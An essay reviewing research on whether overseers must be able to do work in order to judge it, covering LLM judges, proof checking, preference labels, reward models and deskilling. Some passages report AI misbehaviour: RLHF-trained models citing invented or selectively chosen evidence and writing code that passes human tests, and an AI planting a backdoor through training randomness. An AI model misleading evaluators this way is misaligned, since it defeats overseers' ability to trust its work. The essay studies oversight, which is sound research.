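Some experiments have compared judges who can do a task with judges who can't. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning gave students a grammar test. Some weeks later they invited back students from the top and bottom quarters, showed them five other students' completed tests, and asked how many questions each student had got right. On average, the top group's estimates correlated at .66 with the true scores and the bottom group's at .37. The likely reason is that a student who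 thinks a wrong verb form is right will mark it right on anyone's test.

The study is better known for finding that weak students overrate themselves, which critics have challenged on statistical grounds. Some students land in the bottom quarter partly through bad luck, so even if they judge their ability accurately, their estimate will look too high next to their score. Most people also rate themselves above average, which makes the lowest scorers look the most mistaken. These objections matter less for the grading result. If bad luck put some able students in the bottom group, it made the two groups more alike, so the true gap in grading would be larger than the measured one. The small samples are a better reason for caution, because each group had fewer than 20 students and a correlation across only five tests varies a lot by chance.

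Physical experience seems to help too. Salvatore Aglioti and colleagues (2008), in *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players*, showed people films of free throws that stopped at different moments and asked whether the ball would go in. Professional players predicted the result earlier and more accurately than coaches and sports journalists, who had also watched many shots. The players did better even when the film stopped before the ball left the shooter's hand, so they were probably reading the shooter's movements. But predicting a shot from half a second of film is a small part of a coach's job, which is to say what the shooter should change.

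A study of sports officials comes closer to acceptance decisions. In *Gymnastic Judges Benefit from Their Own Motor Experience as Gymnasts*, Alexandra Pizzera (2012) asked 58 gymnastics judges to rate films of a skill on the balance beam. Those who could perform the skill themselves rated it more accurately than those who couldn't, though both groups were qualified judges. Pizzera didn't assign judges to learn the skill, so the groups may also have differed in other ways, such as years in the sport.

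These results suggest that people who can do the work have an advantage on average, as does the link between computer science students' ability to write programs and their ability to repair a single bug. But this evidence doesn't show that people who can do the work are good enough judges, or that everyone else isn't.

### The claim that checking is easier

The question matters most to researchers who want people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Leike (2022), in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, described a plan at OpenAI to have AI systems do research on alignment (getting AI to act as people intend) while people concentrate on evaluating it. He thought this could work because evaluation is easier than generation in many domains. Football spectators can tell who is winning even if they play badly, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build.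 Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to program, although anyone can quickly see whether it works.

Computer science has a formal version of the claim. For the class of problems called NP, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems can't be solved quickly. A completed sudoku, for example, is easy to check even if the puzzle took hours. But the class includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't show that checking is easy in general. Checking is sometimes harder than doing the work. Any programmer can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop.

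Leike's most relevant example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that its reviewers together spend about 12 hours on it. Yet when two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept them.

Agreement of 77% between two committees is less impressive than it sounds, because most papers are rejected. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, the two would agree on 62.5% of them. At 77% agreement and the same acceptance rate, each committee would reject 46% of the papers the other accepted.

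"Easier" can also mean either that checking takes less time or that it takes less skill. NeurIPS reviewers usually write papers in the same field, so the example shows at most that checking takes less time for people who can do the work. Football spectators are a better example of people who judge what they can't do, but they have a scoreboard, and there is no equivalent for a patch.

Leike himself gives exceptions. Most buyers of nutritional supplements can't tell whether a product works or even contains what the label lists, and the market is full of poor ones. If reviewers can't safely run a piece of AI-written code, he thinks rewriting it could be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it. He also imagines an AI that plants a backdoor in another model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. An evaluator who doesn't know this is possible will miss the backdoor.

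In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) thinks that people usually miss flaws they don't know to look for. He expects that if he researched any ordinary object in his house, he would find ways it could have been better that he hadn't noticed when he bought it. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. Wentworth, an alignment researcher, expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to have the same problem. One commenter on his essay reports the opposite experience and mostly finds clever decisions when learning more about popular products. Neither has counted cases, and Wentworth says that a proper test would be costly.

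Another commenter explains why writing code can be easier than checking it. A programmer can keep to methods she understands, but a reviewer has to assess whatever is submitted. A third replies that a good reviewer will send back anything she can't follow. She would still miss problems in code she wrongly believes she understands. The third commenter thinks such code is rare, and Wentworth presumably disagrees.

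Training can make those hidden flaws more common. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that optimisation leaves an AI agent's mistakes concentrated where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. These mistakes may also look different from human ones. If so, a reviewer's success in judging colleagues' work is a poor guide to how well she will judge work from a model trained to satisfy reviewers.

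### Models that answer and judge the same questions

Researchers can test how well a language model answers questions and how well it judges answers to the same questions. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do Before You Judge* with 11 judge models on 21 tasks. Three generally weaker models supplied the answers. Each judge made an acceptance decision on one answer at a time, marking it correct or incorrect. The judge also answered every question itself.

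Models that answered better generally judged better too. They were also much better at judging answers to questions they had answered correctly themselves. On MMLU Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 89% as a judge on the questions it got right and 33% on those it got wrong. F1 is an average of the share of accepted answers that were correct and the share of correct answers that were accepted.

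A judge with no skill could produce almost the same figures, because questions that are too hard for the judge are usually too hard for the weaker models as well. Suppose that 80% of the weaker models' answers are correct on questions the judge can answer, and 20% on questions it can't. A judge that accepts every answer will then have an F1 score of 89% on the first group and 33% on the second.

The real judges leaned towards accepting answers. The share they called correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was correct on MMLU Pro, and 23 to 36 points higher on a set of writing tasks. Lin and colleagues also looked at wrong answers to questions that the judge had answered correctly. Even Llama 3.1 405B caught only around 60% of these on MMLU Pro. If being able to do the work were enough to oversee it, the judges should have caught nearly all of them.

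To separate the judge's skill from the quality of the answers, Lin and colleagues used partial correlation, which measures how closely two things are related after removing what a third can explain. For each question, let G be 1 if the judge answers it correctly, J be 1 if its verdict on the other model's answer is right, and A be 1 if that answer is correct. Each is otherwise 0. Then

r(G,J given A) = [r(G,J) − r(G,A) × r(J,A)] / √[(1 − r(G,A)²) × (1 − r(J,A)²)]

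where r(G,J) is the ordinary correlation between G and J, and so on. Suppose answering and judging correlate at .50. If correct answers are both more common on questions the judge can answer (.50) and easier for it to judge (.70), the partial correlation is only .24. The other half of the original correlation came from easy questions and a habit of saying yes.

Lin and colleagues reported 33 partial correlations, one for each judge on each of three datasets. Of these, 25 were below .3 and none was above .5. They concluded that a model's ability to judge is largely independent of its ability to answer.

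That conclusion is stronger than the figures can support. Two yes-or-no measures that are both "yes" in nearly every case can't correlate highly unless they are nearly identical. If a judge answers 97 of 100 questions correctly and gives 90 correct verdicts, the correlation between answering and judging is at most .53, even if it misjudges all three questions it failed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, several judges were close to this ceiling. On a harder version, one judge's correlation appears as 0 because it answered everything correctly, leaving no failures to compare.

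However, skewed data can't explain all the low correlations. If a judge answers 70% of questions correctly and judges 80% correctly, the correlation between the two could be as high as .76, but the highest partial correlation on MMLU Pro was .29.

The study also tested the ability to produce answers less than it appears to. On MMLU Pro, the judge answered by choosing from a list. On the writing tasks, it answered by choosing between two texts, and judged by saying whether it agreed with another model's choice. Of the three datasets, only GSM8K required the judge to work out an answer without options, and the ceiling effect was worst there. The weak correlations are therefore mostly between choosing an answer and approving another model's choice.

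### Answering before judging

Lin and colleagues strengthened the link by giving each judge its own earlier answer as a reference. The judges were already told to solve each problem before giving a verdict, but they did so while seeing the other model's answer. In the new version, each judge wrote its answer without seeing the other model's, then compared the two. The partial correlations rose by about .35 on average, and 22 of the 33 were above .5.

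Much of this rise follows from the method. A judge that accepts an answer only if it matches its own will be right on every question it answers correctly. On the questions it gets wrong, it will be right only if the answer it is judging is also wrong, but in a different way. If that happens on 40% of those questions, a judge that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly will give 88 correct verdicts, and one that answers 40 correctly will give 64.

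If both judges would have given 75 correct verdicts by the ordinary method, using their own answers helps the first and harms the second. With this method, answering and judging correlate at .74 for the first judge and .61 for the second, so the two skills can be highly correlated even when the method makes judging worse. On MMLU Pro, Lin and colleagues found that the method improved judging only for models that answered more than half of the questions correctly. They expect the threshold to differ on other tasks, and it should, because it depends on how good the ordinary verdicts are and how often two models make the same mistake.

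Kruger and Dunning's students probably did something similar when they graded grammar tests against their own idea of the right answers. This approach works when a question has one right answer, but an engineer who rejected every patch that differed from her own would reject many good ones. She could still list what any correct fix must do before she reads the patches, and if she included the text messages, she would catch the error that all four share. Lin and colleagues did not test their method on this kind of work or on choosing between several answers.

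### Checking proofs step by step

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested error detection on much longer answers. Three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote 200 solutions to problems from recent mathematics olympiads. Human experts marked each of the 1,860 steps, counting a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake or lacked enough justification. They found 42% of the steps wrong. Even with the official solutions, the marking took them more than 500 hours.

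Pandit and colleagues then had each of the three models check its own solutions. For each problem, they compared the share of steps that a model got right when solving (its solve rate) with the share that it marked correctly when checking (its verification rate). The verification rate was higher on all but a few problems. The researchers took this as a hopeful sign that a judge may not need to be as capable as the model it checks.

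But a model that approves every step has a verification rate equal to its solve rate, since it is right about the correct steps and wrong about the rest. A model's verification rate is higher than its solve rate whenever it rejects more bad steps than good ones. Suppose half of the steps are correct, and the model accepts 98% of those but catches only 20% of the errors. It then judges 59% of the steps correctly, compared with a solve rate of 50%, even though it misses four out of five errors.

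Pandit and colleagues tested 29 models as judges and found that the weaker ones approved nearly everything. The averages they report for Llama-3.3-70B imply that it accepted about 98% of correct steps and caught only about 10% of incorrect ones. GPT-5, the best judge, averaged 87% across correct and incorrect steps. Another judge approved a general claim that the solution had proved for only one value.

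The order of the judges from best to worst roughly matched their ability to solve hard mathematics problems. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a judge may need some minimum solving ability to check solutions. Claude Sonnet 4's results fit this idea. It wrote only four fully correct solutions out of 72, and as a judge it could not find the errors in the stronger models' solutions. But stronger models are also better at many other things, so the ranking can't show that solving ability itself makes the difference.

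Giving the model gpt-oss-120B more time to reason also raised its score for checking steps from 61 to 75. For a smaller model, taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick verdicts made almost no difference. Pandit and colleagues suggest that this is because a judge has to follow a proof step by step, and several quick readings can't replace that.

### Recognising facts

A judge can be clearly better at checking facts than at producing them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, and trained eight models on sentences that stated them. They then tested whether each model could supply the right answer, accept it when it was proposed, and reject a false one. Every model learned to verify the facts before it could produce them. When training continued on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce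 the answers collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher level.

The same gap appears in commercial models. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right about 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores that a user proposed and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. If it used these verdicts to choose between a correct and an incorrect score, and guessed when it accepted or rejected both, it would choose correctly 84% of the time, assuming the two verdicts are independent. So a model that selects well may be unable to produce half of the answers it selects.

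A model that produces the right answer does not always verify answers well either. When Davidson and colleagues changed a fact and retrained models on the new version, the models stopped giving the old answer. But when asked, they accepted both the old and new answers as correct. The new training sentences had never stated that the old answer was now wrong. Such a model would get full marks on a test of producing answers, but would approve an out-of-date answer from someone else.

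Commercial models also have trouble rejecting wrong answers that were once right, or nearly right. Davidson and colleagues asked models about weekly American music charts. The models were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held the same position a week earlier or later. Similarly, an engineer who knows how the booking site works now might still approve a patch that calls an old function, because she remembers when it was the right one to use.

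### What different tasks require of a judge

These findings conflict less when one considers how a judge can tell that something is wrong. The essay *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into "easy to verify" and "hard to verify" with dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens, because tasks can be hard to check for different reasons.

Some tasks come with a test that anyone can apply. A customer-service worker can check whether email reminders arrive on time by booking an appointment and waiting for the email. She needs no programming skill, and her verdict on the emails may be as good as an engineer's. The claim that checking work is easier than doing it is most convincing for tasks like this, but her test covers only what she thinks to try.

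Other answers give no sign of being wrong. A judge who sees only that the answer to a sum is 17 has to do the sum to check it. Checking then takes about the same skill as producing the answer, and a judge who works it out first has the advantage that Lin and colleagues found, provided she is usually right.

A proof or a program lies between these cases. A reader can follow an argument she would never have thought of, so judging it can take less ability than producing it. But she must know enough to doubt a step that sounds plausible. The weakest judges in *Hard2Verify* didn't know enough to do this, and they would have looked quite competent on solutions with few errors.

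Recognition may be enough to judge facts, as long as the wrong answers aren't familiar too. Davidson and colleagues treat matters of taste as a separate kind of task, in which people can recognise great writing without being able to produce it or explain what makes it good. An editor's skill is partly of this kind, and there is often no agreed answer to check it against.

Being able to do the work probably helps a reviewer most in spotting omissions, because she has to know in advance what the work should contain. She may know this from solving the problem herself, from a checklist, or from years of hearing engineers discuss similar bugs. An overseer therefore doesn't always have to be able to do the work, but if she can't, she needs another source of that knowledge. If she can, an employer still has to find out whether she uses that ability when she reads someone else's work, since even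 a model that could answer correctly often approved a wrong answer.

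## What preference labels show about the judge

An answer key makes it easy to measure a judge's accuracy, but much of the work people judge doesn't have one. For example, nobody can look up which of two research plans is better. Researchers therefore usually assess a judge of such work by how often it agrees with other judges, and they treat the preference labels of experienced people as the right answers. How much this agreement shows about accuracy depends on why the judges agree.

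### Agreement and accuracy

Suppose two judges each pick the better of two outputs with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If two equally accurate judges make errors independently and agree on 70% of pairs, each could be right about 82% of the time. They would agree just as often if each were right only 18% of the time. If they agree on only 53% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance, each could still be right 62% of the time.

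With three judges, there is no need to assume that all are equally accurate. For each pair of judges,

(2p₁ − 1) × (2p₂ − 1) = 2 × agreement − 1

Suppose the first and second judges agree on 74% of pairs, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. If all three do better than chance, their accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 70%.

These calculations fail if the judges share a bias. Two judges who each pick the longer answer 82% of the time, regardless of quality, will agree on 70% of pairs. If length is unrelated to quality, each will be right only half of the time. When each judge has accuracy p and their errors have a correlation of r, they disagree on a share 2p(1 − p)(1 − r) of pairs. At r = .21, the average that Hossain and colleagues found among ten model judges, 70% agreement implies an accuracy of about 75%. At r = .4, the same agreement implies an accuracy of only 50%.

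Agreement can even come from a test's design. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines a pilot test based on three experts' preferences in 250 pairs. The preferred item came first in 95.6% of pairs, so a program that always picked the first item would have matched the experts that often. A rule that relied only on a word in the file names scored 91.2%. After Wu and colleagues shuffled the positions, all five models they tested still matched the experts on every pair about books, brands and technology. Those pairs were too easy to show which models were better judges.

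In some matters of taste, researchers want to measure people's shared preferences, which can be stable even when individuals hardly agree. For *TasteBench* (2026), a test of how well models predict people's ratings of food, 627 untrained people rated foods. Their agreement was only .077 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the panel's average ranking was fairly reliable, at .825, because averaging removes individual quirks. A food company wants to know what people like on average, so this average is a sensible answer key. But for patches on the booking site, the average opinion could be a shared mistake. Legal work lies somewhere in between. Guha's *LegalBench2* ranks answers by several attorneys' preferences because experts may reasonably disagree about which is better.

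### Ten researchers and 92 pairs of proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Nobody can yet check whether such a proposal would reduce the risks from future AI systems, so the test uses researchers' preferences as the right answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

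Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher, after discussion, scored them at least two points apart and reported strong confidence in both scores. They used that researcher's preference as the label and limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs.

Most of the agreement came from choosing which labels to keep. Before discussion, a researcher's preferences matched those of researchers in the other discussion pair 53% of the time. After discussion, they matched 49% of the time overall, but 68% of the time when held with strong confidence. Strongly confident preferences had already matched 59% of the time before discussion. With only about 70 comparisons at each stage, the rise to 68% could be due to chance. Among proposals written for the same question, requiring a gap of two points raised agreement to 83%, but on only 19 comparisons.

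To estimate how well researchers would do on the final 92 pairs, Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal from one of two researchers who had not discussed it with the labeller. The proposal with the higher score matched the label 77% of the time. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals. If the labels and the comparison scores were equally accurate and made independent errors, 77% agreement would mean each was right about 87% of the time. Even a perfect judge would then match only about 87% of the labels, and a model that matched 60% would be right about 64% of the time.

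The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels. With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually match between 40% and 60%, and all the other models fell within about that range. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it matched only about a quarter on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. The models' written reasons suggest that they favoured the proposal that better answered the question, despite instructions not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' match rate on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. The models therefore disagreed with the researchers partly because they applied a different standard, and a low agreement rate alone can't distinguish that from poor judgement.

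The researchers also had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. The test therefore compares each model working alone with researchers who had talked through their scores. More time to reason raised Fable 5's result from 48% to 60%, but no other model improved in both formats that Baig and colleagues tried.

High general ability didn't guarantee a good result either. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

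Transcripts of the discussions show what kinds of mistakes the labels might contain. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More time might have prevented many of these. But 23% came from different expectations about how AI systems or research techniques would behave, and 21% from different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count. Further discussion could bring two researchers to the same expectation, but someone would have to do the research to find out whether it was correct.

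### Choices scored by results

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scores research decisions by experimental results. A model receives an open-ended problem in AI development, designs an experiment, reads the result and decides what to try next, while a separate coding agent does the programming. The score compares how much computing the model and a human expert need to reach the same result. A model that needs half as much as the expert scores 2.

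Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 across eight tasks, compared with the best expert attempt at each. Sherburn recruited 24 experts, with at least two for each task. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's advantage could be small. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken the lead. Mowshowitz thinks the test may measure experimental design more than taste, and that some of its content may have leaked to the model.

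Opus 5.5 outperformed the experts on TasteVal, while the slightly older Opus 5 scored near chance on TASTE. These are different models, but the tests also involve different tasks. In TASTE, the model predicts which of two finished proposals a particular researcher preferred. In TasteVal, it produces its own experiments and can change course after each result. A model could do well on TasteVal and still be poor at predicting researchers' opinions, or those opinions could be wrong.

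Claude Opus 4.8 shows a similar contrast. It scored near chance on TASTE, but Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used it to build successful research agents in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. The agents' best methods for reducing faults such as deception outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers. The agents trained models with their methods and measured the improvement on public benchmarks. They could revise a method after seeing its score, so they didn't have to know in advance which idea was best. Producing good work by trial and error doesn't guarantee skill at choosing between untested plans.

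Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better research questions.

### Publication decisions as an answer key

Journals show which work editors and reviewers thought worth publishing, and some researchers use that record as an answer key. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares models' proposals with what the same research communities published the following year. The six models it tested matched the communities' broad directions but fell far behind them in concrete approaches. A proposal could still be good even if nobody went on to publish it.

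In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) used the record to test judgement directly. They turned 120 recent management papers into short pitches that gave the research question and theory but left out the methods, results, authors and journal. Judges had to place each pitch in one of four tiers, which reflected the standing of the journal that published the paper. The judges were 11 leading models, tested in March 2026, along with 48 journal editors and editorial board members and 174 junior researchers. The researchers also fine-tuned (further trained) four existing models on 4,479 other pitches labelled with their tiers.

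| Judge | Pitches placed in the correct tier |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% |
| Leading models, average | 31.1% |
| Junior researchers, individual average | 31.7% |
| Editors, individual average | 36.2% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Editors, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Four fine-tuned models | 55.0% to 59.2% |

The majority votes leave out ties, which affected 31 of the 120 pitches for the editors. The fine-tuned models also had an advantage because they had learned from thousands of examples how these journals sort papers. The editors relied on their own sense of the tiers, and each pitch received only about three of their votes. Nobody could expect a perfect score, since the journals had judged full papers, including methods and results that the judges here never saw.

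The best fine-tuned model was Qwen3-4B, a small model trained to return one of the four labels and nothing else. If journal tier is a fair measure of quality, it judges research ideas better than a panel of editors, without having to show that it can do research. That would be a clear case of skill at judging that doesn't depend on skill at producing. But the model didn't have to identify flaws in a pitch or suggest improvements, so the result doesn't test whether it can detect or correct errors.

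Some of this skill may also come from recognising topics and phrases that top journals favour. When Gong and colleagues cut the pitches down to brief statements of the idea, the accuracy of another small fine-tuned model fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. A larger model's accuracy fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, so it had probably learned something about the ideas themselves. Journals' standards also change. A model trained on papers from 2015 to 2020 placed 46.7% of the recent pitches correctly, compared with 58.3% for the same kind of model trained on newer papers. It also rated about 50% more pitches exceptional than it should have.

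The leading models were much better at saying which of two pitches came from the higher tier than at assigning pitches to tiers. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly in 77% of pairs but placed only 39% of pitches in the correct tier. Six of the 11 models never used the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of pitches in a single tier. The editors had a milder form of this problem. They agreed moderately on which pitches were better, but hardly more than chance on which tier each belonged in. A good record at choosing between pitches would therefore overstate how well the models or the editors could decide whether a pitch meets a standard.

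Models show a similar weakness when judging whether a proposed experiment can properly test its hypothesis. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,099 proposals extracted from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, using the reviewers' soundness scores as the answer key. On average, the models approved 92% of the sound proposals and 74% of the unsound ones. When instructed to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, they approved 20% of the unsound proposals, but also only 36% of the sound ones.

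The average rates correspond to a signal-detection sensitivity (d′) of about 0.75 with the ordinary instructions and 0.5 with the strict ones. The strict wording therefore greatly shifted the models' threshold for approval without making them better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. A judge with a d′ of 0.75 would pick the sound proposal from a mixed pair about 70% of the time, yet might approve three-quarters of the unsound proposals it saw alone. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* reports that judgements of novelty are similarly unstable, as small changes to the set-up can produce very different verdicts.

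### From labels to a reward score

Developers usually turn preference labels into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a score r and assumes that

chance that a labeller prefers B to A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. Suppose that, for the booking site, labellers prefer patch B to patch A 73% of the time, and patch A to patch D 73% of the time. Each gap is then about 1 point, which puts B about 2 points above D, so the model predicts that labellers will prefer B to D 88% of the time. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for B, A and D would give the same predictions as −48, −49 and −50, so no score means "good enough to merge".

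The gap between two patches' reward scores also depends on the labellers. If careful labellers prefer B to A 95% of the time, the gap is 2.9 points. If 40% of the labels are random instead, the share preferring B falls to 77% and the gap to 1.2 points, although the patches are the same. If the labellers share a mistaken preference, the gap can be large and favour the worse patch. A reward model trained only on these labels can't distinguish a large difference in quality from a strong shared opinion.

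### Training that wins approval

Once a developer trains a language model to earn a high reward, the labellers' mistakes also affect what the model writes. Wen and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models of the time in the standard way, using reward models based on preferences, and gave people three to ten minutes to judge the answers. After training, the models were better at convincing people that their answers were right, but no better at answering correctly.

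The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and by 18 for programming problems. Nobody had told the trained models to mislead anyone, but some of their answers about the texts used invented or carefully selected evidence to support a wrong conclusion, and some of their faulty programs were harder to read and passed the tests people wrote to check them.

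Training of this kind can also make agreement between labellers misleading, because an answer that convinces one labeller will often convince another for the same reason. Suppose two labellers compare pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong but more convincing, and each labeller picks the wrong answer 82% of the time. They will agree on about 70% of the pairs, the same as two labellers who are each right 82% of the time, but they will each be right only 18% of the time. This is the second solution of the agreement equation.

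Gong and colleagues found little sign that experience made people more accurate. Groups of junior researchers did as well as groups of editors of the same size. Career stage, familiarity with the topic and confidence all failed to predict who would place pitches correctly, although in TASTE strong confidence after discussion was associated with higher agreement. A developer choosing labellers would probably learn more from their accuracy on planted pairs with known answers than from their job titles.

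## How selecting can hide the loss of skill

The case for trusting good selectors depends on their staying able to produce and oversee work even when they only select. An engineer who wrote patches for ten years and now only chooses among AI-written ones could lose the ability to write them, and a colleague who joined after the change might never gain it. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, separates these two cases and points out that records of AI use come mostly from skilled people applying what they already know, while most controlled experiments test students and beginners. Evidence that experts lose skill is therefore scarcer than evidence that learners fail to gain it.

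### Doctors who work with and without AI

The best-known evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor moves a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

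*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors, with an average of nearly 28 years' experience, at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. After that, the AI was on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after its introduction. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The drop has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and it remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

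But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. In the second period, the detection rate even with AI was 25.3%, lower than the rate without AI a few months earlier. If the AI was helping, either the doctors had become much worse or something else had made adenomas harder to find.

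Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, summarise the published criticism, including that two other measures did not fall significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds for one of them, the average number of adenomas found per examination. That number dropped from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, which is almost the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate. But it varies more from patient to patient, so a drop of this size could more easily be due to chance. The other measure, the number of advanced adenomas, didn't change. Advanced adenomas are usually larger and easier to see, so the doctors may have missed mainly the less obvious growths.

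Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the AI and were less focused and motivated without it. A doctor who has stopped looking carefully will miss as many adenomas as one who has forgotten what to look for, but could recover much faster.

A longer study found no decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura and colleagues followed one centre from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half of the examination rooms, and compared 4,712 patients matched on characteristics. According to an *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part. Those who had already found adenomas in at least 25% of patients kept improving in the rooms without AI, and the others showed no significant change. This study didn't assign doctors or patients at random either,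 and it covered only one centre. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

In both studies, the AI pointed out growths while the doctor still carried out the examination and watched the screen. An engineer who only picks patches has given up much more of the work.

### Learning a skill while AI does the work

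Experiments on learners are easier to interpret because researchers can randomly assign who gets AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and was not significantly faster on the tasks.

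The quiz covered debugging, reading code and understanding the library's concepts. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code because programmers can easily correct syntax errors with AI or a web search. Their experiment therefore measured skills that an overseer needs, and it provides little direct evidence about skill at writing code. The gap between the groups was largest on debugging questions, although Shen and Tamkin had not planned that comparison. One likely reason is that programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks, a median of three compared with one in the AI group, and had to resolve them.

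The session took about an hour, and participants had no job that depended on knowing Trio, so the result shows less learning on a first encounter but can't show how large the gap would be after a year. Fan's review describes two larger experiments. In one, by Bastani and colleagues, about 1,000 secondary-school students practised mathematics. Those with access to an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower on later exams without AI than students who never had it. In the other, by Barcaui, 120 people studied with or without a chatbot, and the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

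AI does not always reduce learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a study session raised the test scores of students without AI by 1.02 standard deviations, and access to AI increased that gain by about a quarter. A smaller advantage remained a week later. Some students broke the rules on the first test, but excluding those who reported themselves or whom proctors reported still left an advantage of 0.15 to 0.27 standard deviations. Fan notes that the students who gained had mostly asked the AI to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their advantage once they no longer had AI.

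Results achieved with AI can also give a false idea of what someone can do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases and could request AI only in the second. They were systematically faster with AI than they were afterwards without it. In the final phase, people who had requested AI solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. People chose whether to request AI, so the weaker solvers may simply have requested it more often.

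### Years of practice

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, over a much longer period, from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao looked for a pattern that AI use would probably leave in practice sessions: more problems solved on the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick retries after a failure.

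Users who showed this pattern more strongly gained less in the site's skill rating. Those one standard deviation higher gained about 18 points less, compared with an average gain of about 300. This held for users who had not reached the finals of two major contests that ban AI, but among those who had, the relationship was weak and could have been due to chance. Yao suggests that the contests' qualifying rounds screen out people who let AI practise for them, leaving those who practise with its help.

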